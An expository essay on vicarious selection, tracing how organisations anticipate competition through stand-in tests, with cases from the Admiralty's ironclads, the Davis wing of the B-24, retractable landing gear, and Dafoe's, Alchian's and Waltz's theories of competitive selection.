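# Vicarious selection: how organisations adapt to competition before it acts on them

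## What vicarious selection means

Vicarious selection is a way of adapting to competition before it causes damage. An organisation forms a picture of what will succeed or fail in its environment, tests its options against that picture, and drops the ones that fail. The British Admiralty did this in 1859. The year before, France had begun building *Gloire*, a seagoing warship with iron plates over a wooden hull. Britain had the world's largest fleet of wooden battleships, and no ironclad had sunk any of them. The Admiralty still ordered *Warrior*, a bigger ship with an iron hull as well as armour, and within about two years it stopped building unarmoured wooden battleships. *Warrior*, which never fought a battle, was already in service when ironclads first fought each other in March 1862, in the American Civil War.

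The Admiralty acted because it forecast a defeat by France, in a battle that never happened. It based this forecast on limited evidence. Russian shells had burned a squadron of wooden Ottoman ships at Sinope in 1853, and British gunners had fired at iron plate in trials to see how much it would stop.

"Vicarious" here has its ordinary sense of acting as a substitute. A selection environment is the set of outside conditions that determine which forms persist or spread, such as a war, a market or the air around a wing. A vicarious selector is a substitute that selects among forms before the environment does. The real test would have been a war at sea, and the gunnery trials and the admirals' beliefs about France were vicarious selectors.

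Donald Campbell (1916–1996), an American social psychologist, developed the idea of vicarious selection as part of a theory of how living things gain knowledge, and he soon applied the theory to human groups. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, count his 1965 essay on variation and selection in societies among the earliest and most influential papers of its kind. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian of aircraft design, used Campbell's idea in 1990 to explain such things as wind tunnels. The political scientist Allan Dafoe took the idea from Vincenti in 2015 and applied it to firms and states.

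### Variation, selection and retention

Gravel collects along the edges of a road because passing tyres knock stones in all directions. Stones that land in the traffic get knocked again, while those that land at the side stay put. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, use this example to show that the principle Darwin found in biology also works without biology. It requires things that differ (here, in where they come to rest), a steady condition that favours some differences over others, and that whatever passes should last.

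Campbell had put this more formally in 1960, in a passage he reprinted in his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* in 1997. He listed three requirements: a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces the selected variants. In a trade, firms vary in how they do things, and customers and creditors select among them. Retention comes from the habits, manuals and training that let a firm repeat next year what worked this year. Retention and variation also conflict. Salt crystals can't form in a solution that is too hot, because the particles never settle, or at absolute zero, because nothing moves into place. Similarly, a firm that rewrites its methods every month never settles on what works, but it can't find better methods if it never changes them.

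Campbell called the variation "blind" because explorers who go beyond what anyone knows cannot tell beforehand which attempts will work. He did not mean that the variation was random. *The blind man's knowing*, a post to an online forum for humanities scholars, relays Vincenti's comparison to a blind man with a cane on an unfamiliar street, who walks with purpose and intelligence and finds the kerb by tapping.

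Selection of this kind need not make anything better suited to its surroundings. Campbell pointed out that his scheme fitted his relatives' Appalachian free churches as well as it fitted science, and that it also fitted the descent of the Romance languages. Yet Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, since Romanian, he wrote, would do as well with a dozen or so loan words for gathering cork. Sharks and killer whales, by contrast, come from very different ancestors but have similar shapes, partly because the same laws of moving water acted on both. So anyone who explains an organisation's habits by selection has to name the outside condition that the habits fit, and show that other habits would have fared worse under it.

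### How a stand-in works

None of this yet explains how the Admiralty changed its ships without losing any. Campbell argued that foresight, which looks like an exception to the scheme, is a product of earlier selection. Bickhard and Campbell argue this by elimination. If a process regularly meets some outside requirement, and no selection is acting on it now, then either it does so by luck or something guided it there. Luck can explain a single success but hardly a regular run of them. Any guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. This is a strong argument against foresight from nowhere, but it leaves open what the earlier selection was for, which matters a good deal.

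Campbell's favourite examples are the senses. Gary Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, a book-length defence of the theory, illustrates them with a blind man looking for the door in an unfamiliar house. Using only his hands, the man bumps into walls and furniture and may fall down the stairs. If he has a cane, the cane hits the obstacles instead. A device that sends out infrared waves and turns the distance of each object into a musical pitch would give him something close to sight, because he could search the room from where he stands. Similarly, a bat without echolocation could leave a dark cave only by flying into the walls until it happened on the opening. In the 1997 paper Campbell ranked vision as the most important of all vicarious processes.

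Thought carries the substitution further. Someone fitting a piano into a living room can look around, imagine moving the sofa, notice that the piano would block the bookcase, and imagine another arrangement before lifting anything. In the piano shop, the same person can do this from memory. Others' trials can also substitute for one's own. Scouts explore for a migrating band, and apes avoid places where they find the dismembered bodies of other apes, and so learn from acts that were fatal to others. Language lets scouts report what they found without anyone else making the trip. Campbell arranged these processes in a hierarchy of eleven levels, from genetic adaptation at the bottom to science at the top.

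At each level above the genetic one, the stand-in has two parts. The first is a criterion that earlier trials have shaped, such as the feeling that a gap is too narrow for a piano. The second is a new round of trial and error, in which options come up and the criterion rules out most of them. The remaining options are tried in action, where the real environment still determines whether they work.

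Vicarious selection reduces the harm done by failures. In natural selection, a bad variant kills its carrier, and improvement takes generations. In the piano case, a bad variant wastes only a second's thought. The Admiralty's trials used up some iron plate, where the real test would have destroyed ships and killed crews. Stand-ins also allow many trials in the time the environment takes for one, including trials of events that have not happened yet.

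Cziko, who sides with Campbell, concedes that Campbell never did psychological experiments to support his account of thought and considered it very hard to test. It is hard to accept from an analogy with canes alone that vision fundamentally works by blind trial and error. Applying the idea to organisations requires only the weaker claim that people discard options by an inner test before acting on any of them, which few would dispute.

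### Why stand-ins go wrong

In *Evolution and Cognition*, Campbell argued that a belief is justified only if it is plausible that the object itself helped select the belief. His example was a radar echo that suggests an aeroplane is present. A detailed pattern in the echo makes it more plausible that an aeroplane helped select the belief, and a pattern that the radar set could have produced by itself makes it less so. A tight flock of birds can still be mistaken for an aeroplane, because it can return much the same echo and the echo carries only some of the information about an aeroplane. Any stand-in that works from partial information will accept whatever matches on that part.

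Selection criteria can also become wrong as conditions change. Campbell (1975), in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution and the Concept of Original Sin*, insisted that an adaptation is always wisdom about past environments, and that when conditions change radically it may become "worse than useless". A taste for sweetness was a good guide to nourishment when sugar was scarce, but it is a poor one in a supermarket. Firms and armies also keep criteria that suited earlier conditions, such as a budget rule from a time of cheap credit or a doctrine from the last war.

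The stand-in is also shaped by things other than what it represents. Campbell compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street scene, which depends partly on the street and partly on the size of the stones and the colour of the cement. When a social group carries the knowledge, the cement is whatever holds the group together, and beliefs may survive because they keep the peace among colleagues or protect a department. A navy's estimate of its enemy may reflect the enemy, but it may also reflect the navy's wish for a larger budget, and the written estimate will look much the same either way.

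*The Organization of Knowledge* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) objects that Campbell never explained what makes a stand-in represent its object. The paper looks for the answer in organisation, in how the stand-in regulates behaviour and internal state. The objection matters in practice because, without some such condition, one could call any belief a vicarious selector. To count as one, a belief about rivals should at least guide decisions and change when the rivals do.

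Rivals raise a further difficulty because they are forecasting too. The laws of moving water stayed the same while sharks evolved, but a navy that builds ironclads because it expects others to build them changes what the others should expect. In 1975, Campbell warned that where each innovation alters the conditions of selection, nothing steadies the process, and that vicarious selection, with social imitation as his example, could help produce a runaway process.

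### Dafoe's definition

Dafoe defined vicarious selection as the process by which an organism, firm or state anticipates what its environment will reward or punish and adapts in advance. He came to the idea while writing about technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Vicarious selection is a mechanism in his wider theory, military-economic adaptationism, which holds that long and intense competition pushes societies and their technology towards whatever wins.

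He claims the process has three effects. First, competition comes to favour foresight itself, as well as particular weapons or products, because those who anticipate well gain an advantage over those who have to learn from their own defeats. Second, adaptation speeds up because nobody has to wait for the losers to die. Third, the ultimate cause is no longer visible. A historian who reads the Admiralty's papers will find worried officials and arguments about iron, but no instance of selection, because the officials acted before it could occur.

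The advantage of speed depends on the stand-ins being right more often than not, for reasons Campbell had already given. The claim that competition is a hidden cause is the boldest of the three and the hardest to check, because organisations would escape harm both if competition were so fierce that they all avoided it and if it were too weak to hurt any of them.

### Failure, copying and anticipation

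Campbell remarked that natural selection is much more likely to act on neighbourhood laundries than on nations, which are too few. A city might have a hundred laundries, ten of which use a new, cheaper process.

The mix can change because the unfit fail. Suppose that each year one in ten of the old-fashioned laundries closes and a newcomer with the cheaper process opens in its place. The cheaper process reaches a majority after six years, by which time some 42 owners have gone out of business and none has changed his mind.

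It can also change because the survivors copy. Owners see the ten prospering, or see a neighbour close, and switch. This is much quicker, and most of the original owners are still there afterwards. But they can only do this once someone else has visibly profited or suffered.

Or the owners see the price of the new machine, work out what a competitor could charge with it, and order one before any competitor does. Every business in the city might switch within a season without any of them closing, and a researcher who measured competition by counting bankruptcies would conclude that there had been no competition.

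In practice the last two overlap. Campbell counted learning from another's fate as vicarious, and someone who copies after a neighbour's ruin is also forecasting that the same could happen to him. The useful distinction is between acting on results that others have already had and acting on a forecast of results nobody has had yet. People also copy for reasons unconnected with results.

There are only about two hundred nations and they seldom cease to exist, so selection through failure can have little effect on them. If competition shapes what states want, it would have to do so mostly through copying and anticipation.

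### Proximal and structural causes

A proximal cause is the immediate reason for a decision, such as a belief, a value, an order or a law. The Admiralty's belief that French ironclads could beat its wooden ships was the proximal cause of its decision to build *Warrior*.

A structural cause is a feature of the wider situation that explains why such beliefs and decisions arise, or why they last. Severe naval rivalry would be a structural cause of *Warrior* if any admirals in that position would eventually have come to the same belief, or would have lost their posts or their war to people who held it.

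The two can occur in the same decision, but people disagree over which one explains it, and they disagree most about goals. Organisations often pursue competitive goals, such as growth, market share, military strength or a lead in technology, with a conviction that seems to be their own. There are three main explanations. The first is competition, in which organisations that wanted other things either failed or foresaw that they would fail and changed what they wanted. The second is imitation for the sake of acceptance, in which a state acquires a modern navy because respectable states have one, whether or not the ships would win. The third is that leaders' beliefs and choices determined the goals, and that other leaders in the same situation would have wanted something else.

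## Vincenti's example: testing a wing before it flies

Aircraft design is an unusually clear example of vicarious selection because many of the stand-ins are physical things, such as models and wind tunnels, and engineers can find out how good they were once the aircraft flies. Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) joined a laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government body that later became NASA, in 1940. After the war he ran one of the country's first large supersonic wind tunnels. He turned to history in the late 1960s and wrote case studies of how engineers make decisions when they don't know enough.

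### The filters a wing passes

A wing design goes through about six filters, each more expensive and more realistic than the last. The first is the engineer's own judgement, which costs almost nothing. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti said that engineers winnow their ideas mentally before testing any, and that historians can't observe this. His example was the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge in Wales from the 1840s. Its engineers rejected a suspension bridge because it was too flexible for trains, and an arch because it would have blocked the masts of naval ships. That left a giant iron tube with the trains running inside. But the engineers could not predict by judgement alone how such a tube would fail. Tests showed that the thin plate along the top buckled under compression, which was new to everyone.

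The design group takes a few meetings to reach a judgement and catches mistakes that one person misses, though it tends to exclude ideas that none of its members believe. It also settles questions that no instrument can test. Vincenti (1986), in *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design*, described design as a hierarchy, with the purpose of the aircraft at the top and the cross-section of the wing at the bottom. Problems near the bottom are well defined, but near the top even the form of the answer is often unclear.

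Calculation used to take a lot of labour. Each wind-tunnel group in Vincenti's laboratory had six to ten women working desk calculators, and jobs that now take seconds could take them months. Calculation also misses whatever the equations omit. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes a case from 1946. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had calculated the drag of triangular wings at supersonic speed, treating air as frictionless, and found that moving the thickest part of the wing forward could cut drag sharply. Vincenti's team built two wings, one thickest a fifth of the way back and the other thickest halfway back. The first had more drag, contrary to Puckett's result.

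The reason was friction. Air next to a wing flows either in smooth layers (laminar flow) or in chaotic eddies (turbulent flow). Turbulent air causes more friction and dries a wet surface faster. The team coated both wings with a liquid that was mainly glycerine, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. Flow was laminar over about three quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first, so the first wing's shape had reduced one kind of drag but increased drag from friction.

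Designers in the 1930s had to test wing sections in wind tunnels because nobody could calculate the friction on them well enough, according to a passage from Vincenti's 1990 book quoted in *eng qua eng*, a set of reader's notes. Tunnel tests include friction, but usually at the wrong scale. How air flows over a wing depends partly on the Reynolds number, which is the air's density times its speed times the wing's size, divided by the air's viscosity. A one-tenth scale model in the same air at the same speed has a tenth of the full wing's Reynolds number, so its flow may turn turbulent in a different place. Compressing the air in the tunnel makes up some of the difference. Models also lack the rivets, dents and gaps of a real wing.

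A prototype has real engines, real weight and a pilot, who may die in it. The crew's experience of handling it also counts. But mechanics build and maintain a prototype with more care than a factory can give each of hundreds of aircraft. Problems can also appear after production starts. In April 1938 the first of the US Navy's new Brewster Buffalo fighters were already coming off the production line, but the aircraft reached only 250 miles per hour. According to a NASA history on Google Arts & Culture, the Navy quickly arranged tests in a wind tunnel big enough for the whole aircraft.

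Service use is the selection environment itself, with ice, rough repairs and enemy fire. It leaves nothing out, but people die in it. It also tests everything at once, so a crew that runs short of fuel cannot tell whether the wing section, the engines or the load is to blame.

### The Davis wing

In 1937 David Davis, a self-taught inventor, offered a new wing section to Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego. Consolidated built flying boats for the Navy, and its engineers were studying wings for long-range aircraft. Some thought that flying boats had a limited future and that the company needed Army business to grow or even survive. The study was thus partly preparation for a change in the market that had not yet happened.

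Most American designers chose their wing sections from a NACA catalogue of tested shapes, but Davis had his own shape and would not disclose the formula. In *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet*, Benitez (2026) reports that every institution Davis approached was sceptical, partly because he had no credentials and partly because trained engineers could see no scientific reason for the section to work. Vincenti judged Davis's geometry ingenious but also found no valid basis for it in fluid mechanics.

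Davis had no wind tunnel, so he borrowed a Packard car, fixed a flat board to its roof and stood his models upright on the board. He photographed pressure gauges inside the car as it drove at high speed, either on back roads or along an abandoned railway (accounts differ). After about two years he decided that searching through his family of shapes this way would take the rest of his life. He then sat in a chair for three days, concluded that the constants in his equations should be plus one and minus one, and checked the resulting shape on the Packard. He never explained his theoretical grounds.

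Consolidated paid for a proper test at Caltech. In late August and early September 1937, Clark Millikan and his staff compared Davis's model with one of Consolidated's own, which used a NACA section. The Davis results were so good that they suspected an error. They remeasured both models and found their outlines accurate enough. They tested the Davis model twice more, some weeks apart, and the results of all three tests agreed almost perfectly. Consolidated's model had arrived with a poor finish, so they polished it until it was as smooth as the Davis model, but its results still showed nothing unusual.

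Lift was part of the puzzle. As the staff tilted the Davis model, its lift rose at about the rate calculated from the usual theory for frictionless air, although friction should have made it rise more slowly. Theodore von Kármán, who directed the laboratory, pointed out that the usual theory was only an approximation and that a more accurate one gave a higher rate. The result was therefore possible, but the rate was still 7 to 13 per cent higher than for most wings tested there, and Millikan could not explain why. Designers had little use for the extra lift and cared more about the drag, which was about 10 per cent lower than that of Consolidated's model at the lift needed for long-range cruising.

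Millikan also worried that the advantage might have come from the model's small scale and not from the wing's shape. To fit long, narrow wings into a ten-foot tunnel, the model makers had made them unusually small from front to back. The repeat tests could not settle the question because they used the same model. Reuben Fleet, Consolidated's president, was apparently less critical, and within three weeks he had reported the result to an admiral.

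According to Benitez, Consolidated repeated the comparison in a newer tunnel in August 1938, found "20 percent better performance", and then committed to building an aircraft with the wing. The 10 per cent figure is better evidence because it comes from Vincenti's study of the Caltech tests and refers to drag at a stated condition, whereas Benitez doesn't say which kind of performance improved by 20 per cent. But the 10 per cent applied only to a model wing. If the wing accounts for half of an aircraft's drag in cruise, cutting the wing's drag by 10 per cent cuts the whole aircraft's drag by 5 per cent, and the aircraft flies about 5 per cent further on the same fuel.

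Consolidated chose the wing for its new bomber, the B-24, on wind tunnel results, before any aircraft had flown with it. Benitez's account, that the company chose it after seeing it perform on a flying boat, doesn't fit the dates. The flying boat first flew in May 1939, but the Army had ordered the prototype bomber in March, and Vincenti dates the choice of wing to 1938. American factories later built more than 18,000 B-24s.

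### Why the advantage shrank

The later explanation for the tunnel results is laminar flow. Davis's section stayed thick unusually far back. On such a section, air pressure can keep falling over more of the surface, which tends to keep the flow laminar. NACA engineers were by then designing sections for this effect. *Lift and Drag Tests of Three Airfoil Models with Fowler Flaps* (Abbott and Turner, December 1941) compared a Davis section with a NACA low-drag section for Consolidated's next bomber, the B-32. The tests used a tunnel with a very smooth airstream, mostly with the air compressed to three or four atmospheres. The Davis section did well in the range used for cruising and climbing. NACA's section had less drag up to a lift coefficient (lift adjusted for speed, air density and wing area) of about 0.7, and the Davis section was better above that.

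Both models were smooth, however, and roughness easily disrupts laminar flow. Hush-Kit's *The Theory, the Myths, and the Few Fighters* (2026) describes 1945 flight tests of a P-63A fighter in which the flow turned turbulent near the front edge of the wing. Careful sanding, priming and painting kept it laminar for 60 per cent of the way back. Benitez mentions later tests in which a little roughness on the front edge of the Davis wing raised its drag significantly. Consolidated used flush rivets to keep the upper surface smooth, but crews on wartime airfields could hardly keep a bomber as clean as a tunnel model.

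None of these tests measured the flow over a B-24 in service, so the loss of laminar flow there is an inference, though a strong one. Later wind-tunnel tests found no marked advantage for the Davis section over others of its time. The complete B-24 had about the same best ratio of lift to drag as the older B-17, even though its wing was longer and narrower, which by itself reduces drag. So the Caltech staff had measured their model correctly, but the model was a poor guide to how much the section would improve a bomber's performance.

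### Vincenti's model

Vincenti drew this case and four others together in the last chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), where he adopted Campbell's scheme of variation, selection and retention. In his version, engineers can select by direct trial, building the thing and using it, or by vicarious trial, testing a model or making a calculation.

Vincenti's main addition is that knowledge from one round changes both what engineers think of trying in the next and how well they can test it. NACA's catalogue of wing sections helped in both ways, because designers could start from shapes that worked and compare new ones with them. As knowledge builds up over many rounds, engineers can therefore reject more designs before anyone builds them.

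Vincenti distinguished between blindness in what engineers try and unsureness in how they select. Davis's wing involved a lot of both. His formula gave no good reason to expect a low-drag wing, and Millikan did not know whether the good result would hold at full size. A NACA engineer who shaped a section to keep the pressure falling was less blind, and smoother tunnels reduced unsureness.

Engineers may also drop a design but keep what they learned from it. Later engineers built only a few more bridges like the Britannia, but they applied what its designers had learned about buckling to cranes and ships' hulls. The Davis section also fell out of use after the war. Anyone who judges a selection process by its surviving products will miss the knowledge that engineers kept.

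### Retractable landing gear

"Blind" is an awkward word for trained people who work towards a goal. Vincenti returned to this problem in a 1994 article on retractable landing gear in *Technology and Culture*. Around 1930 it was not obvious, as it seems now, that folding the wheels away in flight was an improvement. It removed the drag of the wheels and struts, but added weight, expense and machinery that could jam. Boeing's Monomail of 1930 had retractable wheels, but Jack Northrop, a leading American designer, kept fixed wheels on his Gamma of 1932 and enclosed them in streamlined covers known as trousers.

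In hindsight, Northrop's choice looks like an anomaly, a word Vincenti put in quotation marks in his title. He argued that the choice was reasonable given what anyone knew then. Neither Northrop nor the designers who chose retractable landing gear knew that nearly everyone would adopt it.

The value of retracting the wheels depended heavily on speed. The power needed to push wheels through the air rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so fixed wheels take about 4.6 times as much power at 250 miles per hour as at 150. The weight of the retracting machinery doesn't rise in the same way. As aircraft got faster, retraction became worthwhile, and Northrop's company adopted it too. Some small aircraft, such as the Cessna 172, still have fixed wheels because the simpler design makes sense at their lower speeds.

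Vincenti replaced "blind" with "unforesighted", which keeps Campbell's meaning but more clearly allows for purpose, skill and good reasons. It also makes the claim easier to check, since evidence that designers knew the outcome in advance would count against it. The claim held in the landing-gear case, but that is one case, and Vincenti, who proposed the model, chose it. Almost any history in which people tried several things can be described as variation and selection, so the useful part of the model is its claim about what people could foresee and how they tested their options.

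### Precise tests and accurate ones

The near-perfect agreement between the Caltech runs showed that the test was precise, meaning that it gave the same result each time. But repetition alone can't establish accuracy, which is how closely the result matches what happens in flight. DeLoach (2002), in *Tactical Defenses Against Systematic Variation in Wind Tunnel Testing*, warned that unexplained systematic variation can bias even the averages of wind-tunnel measurements. A polished model creates a similar problem because it is too smooth in every run.

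Choosing the best score makes this worse, because a design can score well either by being good or by happening to suit the test. Suppose that true differences in drag between wing sections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that the tunnel's lasting errors, which recur in every repeat, follow a bell curve of the same width. The best estimate of a section's true advantage is then its measured advantage multiplied by 3² / (3² + 3²), or one half. A section that measures 10 per cent better than average is probably about 5 per cent better. Testing the section again in the same tunnel would not change this estimate, but flying it would make the estimate more accurate.

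Flight usually provides this correction within months or a few years, as the Navy found with the Buffalo. It works best for the aircraft as a whole. The B-24 was a success, so its service record gave no strong reason to doubt the Davis section. It took separate tests comparing the section with others to find out what it contributed.

If nobody ever flew the aircraft, designers would keep picking the section with the best tunnel score and varying it. Each round would bring some real improvement and some that existed only in the tunnel, and the designers could not tell which was which. They might end up with delicate shapes that worked only when polished. Their scores would keep rising, and their confidence probably would too. They could not easily improve the tunnel either, because they would have no flights to check it against.

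Many organisations are in a similar position when they make their largest decisions. The British Admiralty, for example, never learned whether its forecast of defeat by France was right. Acting on a forecast often prevents the event that would have tested it. A firm that drops a product because it expects a rival to defeat it will not find out whether it was right.

Without that correction, people can still compare stand-ins that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Vincenti's team learned about friction on triangular wings because the tunnel results differed from Puckett's calculation. Agreement between stand-ins is much weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Ten analysts who all start from the same estimate of a rival's strength are much like the Caltech staff, who tested one small, polished model three times.

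## The case for competition as the underlying cause

The engineers at Consolidated already wanted an aircraft that flew further on the same fuel when they used a wind tunnel to help them choose a wing. Dafoe makes the larger claim that competition can also shape an organisation's goals, such as military power or growth.

### Dafoe's argument

Dafoe set out the theory in 2015 in *On Technological Determinism*, an article in the journal Science, Technology & Human Values. He was arguing with social constructivists, who study how the disputes and choices of particular people shaped technologies such as the bicycle. Many of them used "technological determinism" mainly as a criticism. Dafoe thought they described the choices well but left long trends unexplained. For example, deeper archaeological layers generally contain the remains of simpler societies, though nobody planned the trend toward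 complexity.

Dafoe's explanation starts from the fact that every way of living uses resources. Most groups may ignore a new weapon or a new kind of factory. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others will eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe recalled the old argument that technology only opens a door, and replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

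The argument holds even if most groups don't want the new thing. Suppose that twenty rival states each have a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new weapon in any decade, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty hold back is 36 per cent over one decade but only 0.6 per cent over five. Real states watch each other, and a treaty can make one state's restraint depend on another's, so the true chance that all hold back may be higher. But the more rivals there are, and the longer they compete, the less likely they all are to hold back.

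The theory needs three conditions, which correspond to Campbell's variation, selection and retention. Societies must differ, or be able to differ, in ways that affect their military or economic strength. Competition must be intense enough, for long enough, that weaker ways of living lose people, land or money to stronger ones. The stronger ways must then last and spread, by conquest, growth or copying. A society that escapes one of these conditions is freer to live as it likes, as Japan was for about two centuries before American steamships arrived in 1853.

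If the conditions hold, societies under the same pressure should become alike in whatever affects their strength, but can still differ in other things, such as music. People may also be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while but have little influence over the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, summarises Dafoe's article this way.

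The process also does not favour human welfare as such. Dafoe mentions farming, which spread even though the typical person's health probably got worse for a long time afterwards. This is good evidence that a way of life can spread without making people better off, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. Farming populations may have grown until they could no longer live by hunting, even with no rivals nearby.

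The immediate reasons why firms pursue profit and states pursue power are cultural, because people believe in enterprise or national greatness and teach their children to. Dafoe accepts this but adds that these cultures may ultimately exist because societies needed them to survive. Culture would then be the proximal cause and competition the structural one. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, borrows an example from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A seventh-century Arab soldier would have said that he fought because God and the Prophet willed it. He could have been sincere, and states with such beliefs could still have been more likely to build empires.

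Historians who study events in detail seldom see competition at work, because people anticipate it, as the Admiralty did, and because war is rare in any given decade and place. Dafoe compares the constructivists to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones, and who dismiss a colleague who notices that the water level follows the Moon. The comparison shows that a cause can be real before anyone knows how it works. But Dafoe's theory is less precise than a tide table, because it doesn't predict when a society must modernise or fail.

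### From means to goals

In Vincenti's cases, wind-tunnel tests led to changes in the wing but not in the aircraft's purpose. Dafoe applies vicarious selection to the purpose itself, a step that Vincenti's cases do little to support. The closest example is Consolidated's interest in Army business, which was partly about survival.

An organisation needs a higher test to choose between goals, and in Dafoe's theory this test is survival. But the wish to survive doesn't by itself replace anyone's other goals. If a monastery starts brewing beer because it can't afford a new roof, the monks still want to pray, and they brew only to raise the money.

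Ordinary administration could turn brewing from a means into a goal without anyone deciding to change what the monastery was for. The brewery pays for everything, so it has first claim on the budget, and the library gets what is left. The abbot sets a target in barrels because barrels are easy to count. When he dies, the monks elect the brother who ran the brewery, since another bad year could close the monastery. The new abbot prefers novices who can keep accounts. Forty years later, most of the monks have never known the monastery without a brewery, and they are proud of outselling the abbey down the river.

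One could test whether the goal has really changed by removing the pressure, for example by having a benefactor pay for the roof. If the monks then go back to their books, beer was still a means, but if they build a second brewery, it has become a goal.

Promotion can greatly change what a company's leaders value, even if no manager changes their mind. Suppose that at each of a company's four levels of promotion, managers who put market share first are one and a half times as likely to rise as those who put the product first. If the two groups start equal in number, those who put market share first will outnumber the others at the top by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1.

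Promotion rules and budgets are vicarious selectors if they reflect someone's view of what competition will reward. Levinthal (2017), in *Mendel in the C-Suite*, gives the fullest account of how they work in a firm. He compares the executive to Gregor Mendel, who could not design a pea plant but could choose which plants to cross. The executive can't know which project will succeed, so she backs several promising ones and culls them by her own criteria. Levinthal calls this an "artificial selection" environment. The market pays only the firm as a whole, and the firm's accounts and pay rules determine how much of a profit or loss reaches each department.

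The firm needs its own criteria because market results come late. Levinthal compares this to a problem Arthur Samuel faced in the 1950s when writing a program that learned to play draughts. The final win or loss was a poor guide to learning because it did not show which earlier moves had helped. Samuel therefore had the program reward moves that led to positions it already rated highly. Milestones provide similar interim feedback on a new product. An executive has only beliefs to go on at first, then test markets and milestones, and eventually sales.

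Levinthal distinguishes two levels of change. Projects come and go under a given set of criteria, and the criteria themselves change more slowly. His example is Intel, which thought of itself as a memory-chip company. But Intel assigned factory space by profit margin, which gradually moved production towards microprocessors while the official technology strategy still favoured memory. Eventually the company changed its strategy and research to match.

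Intel is good evidence that a budget rule can change what a company is trying to do before its leaders change their minds. It is weaker evidence that companies anticipate competition, because the rule was based on margins that products were already earning. Competition also changed only an intermediate goal, leading in memory chips, and not Intel's higher goal of making a profit. Dafoe's theory has to explain the higher goal as well.

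Levinthal allows that internal criteria may differ from the market's. A loose connection lets a firm back a project whose value isn't yet visible, but it also allows stubbornness and foolishness. Existing customers can also mislead a firm. Established makers of disk drives found that their customers disliked a new class of drive, while another group of buyers, still hidden, strongly favoured it. In a hierarchy, the criteria tend to reflect the beliefs of whoever is at the top. A firm may therefore pursue market share because its market requires it, or because its chief executive wrongly thinks so, and the budgets and targets would look the same either way.

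### Alchian's firms and Waltz's states

Economists had already argued that competition can make firms look purposeful when they are not. By the 1940s, evidence was growing that managers did not calculate the most profitable course and perhaps could not. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) replied that economists could still predict a good deal about an industry even if every firm acted at random.

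Alchian imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers wise. If the petrol moves to another road, traffic appears there instead, though no driver has changed route. The petrol stands for profit. *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (Fraser Institute, 2023) opens with a passage from Alchian which says that a firm needs only some profit, not the most possible, and that its reasons for doing what it did don't matter. Another economist, Stephen Enke, remarked that on a cold night flies die outside a warm house that are just as clever as the flies inside, so nobody credits the ones inside with unusual intelligence.

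Alchian then made the model more realistic by letting firms copy each other and learn by trial and error. But the random version already makes goals hard to explain by competition, because if motives don't matter to survival, competition doesn't select for any particular motive. A baker who loves bread and happens to make a profit survives as well as one who loves money. Competition would favour the love of money only if loving money regularly led to better results. This is plausible where conditions change often, because a baker who ignores her accounts will notice too late that her bread no longer makes a profit.

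Other economists doubted the mechanism. Sidney Winter pointed out that a firm that does well by accident may not know what to repeat, and its rivals may not know what to copy. Edith Penrose wrote in 1952 that nothing about how firms form ensures that there will always be more of them than can survive. So a poorly adapted firm may survive for years.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states to firms in a market. In his account, competition causes states that act imprudently to decline or disappear, and states also imitate those that succeed, a process he called socialisation. This reasoning, which Rendall traces to Alchian and Enke though Waltz cited neither, allowed Waltz to predict how states would tend to behave without assuming that their leaders were rational or that people naturally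 lust for power.

Penrose's objection is stronger for states, because so few of them die. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all still exist, though they dropped out of the competition among great powers. When states do die, their policies may have little to do with it. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is hard to argue that the Swiss and the Swedes had much better foreign policies.

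Waltz replied that fortunes rise and fall in an industry with a few large firms, even though hardly any go bankrupt. Rendall develops this reply by arguing that modern states survive easily but have difficulty remaining great powers, and that those that manage it tend to behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible. The goals of great powers also affect other states more than the goals of weaker states do, much as Walmart affects retailing more than any corner shop does. This argument rescues the theory but narrows it to explaining why the strongest states seek power, leaving open what the others want.

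Rendall also argues that selection inside a state can work against selection between states. Voters in liberal democracies value security highly, so politicians who gamble on expansion are less likely to stay in office. Competition abroad may still favour expansion, and he expects this pressure to prevail most often in authoritarian great powers, where domestic politics restrains leaders less.

### Two ways to raise an average

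As with the laundries, a goal can become more common with or without failures. Suppose three firms of equal size spend 40, 50 and 60 per cent of their budgets on winning market share, an average of 50 per cent. If the first firm fails and the other two divide its business equally, the average rises to 55 per cent. The average also rises to 55 per cent if no firm fails but the first raises its spending to 55 per cent.

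A simple formula separates the two. Let s be a firm's share of the industry and g the percentage it spends on winning market share, and let a prime (′) mark the later value. The industry average is the sum of s × g over all firms, and it changes by:

Σ (s′ − s) g + Σ s′ (g′ − g)

The first sum measures how far firms with high spending have gained share from the others. The second measures the change in spending within firms. If the first firm fails, its share falls from one third to zero and the other two rise from one third to one half. The first sum is then −40/3 + 50/6 + 60/6 = 5, and the second is zero. If the first firm raises its spending by 15 instead, the first sum is zero and the second is 15/3 = 5. Biologists use an equivalent formula, the Price equation, to separate selection from other kinds of change.

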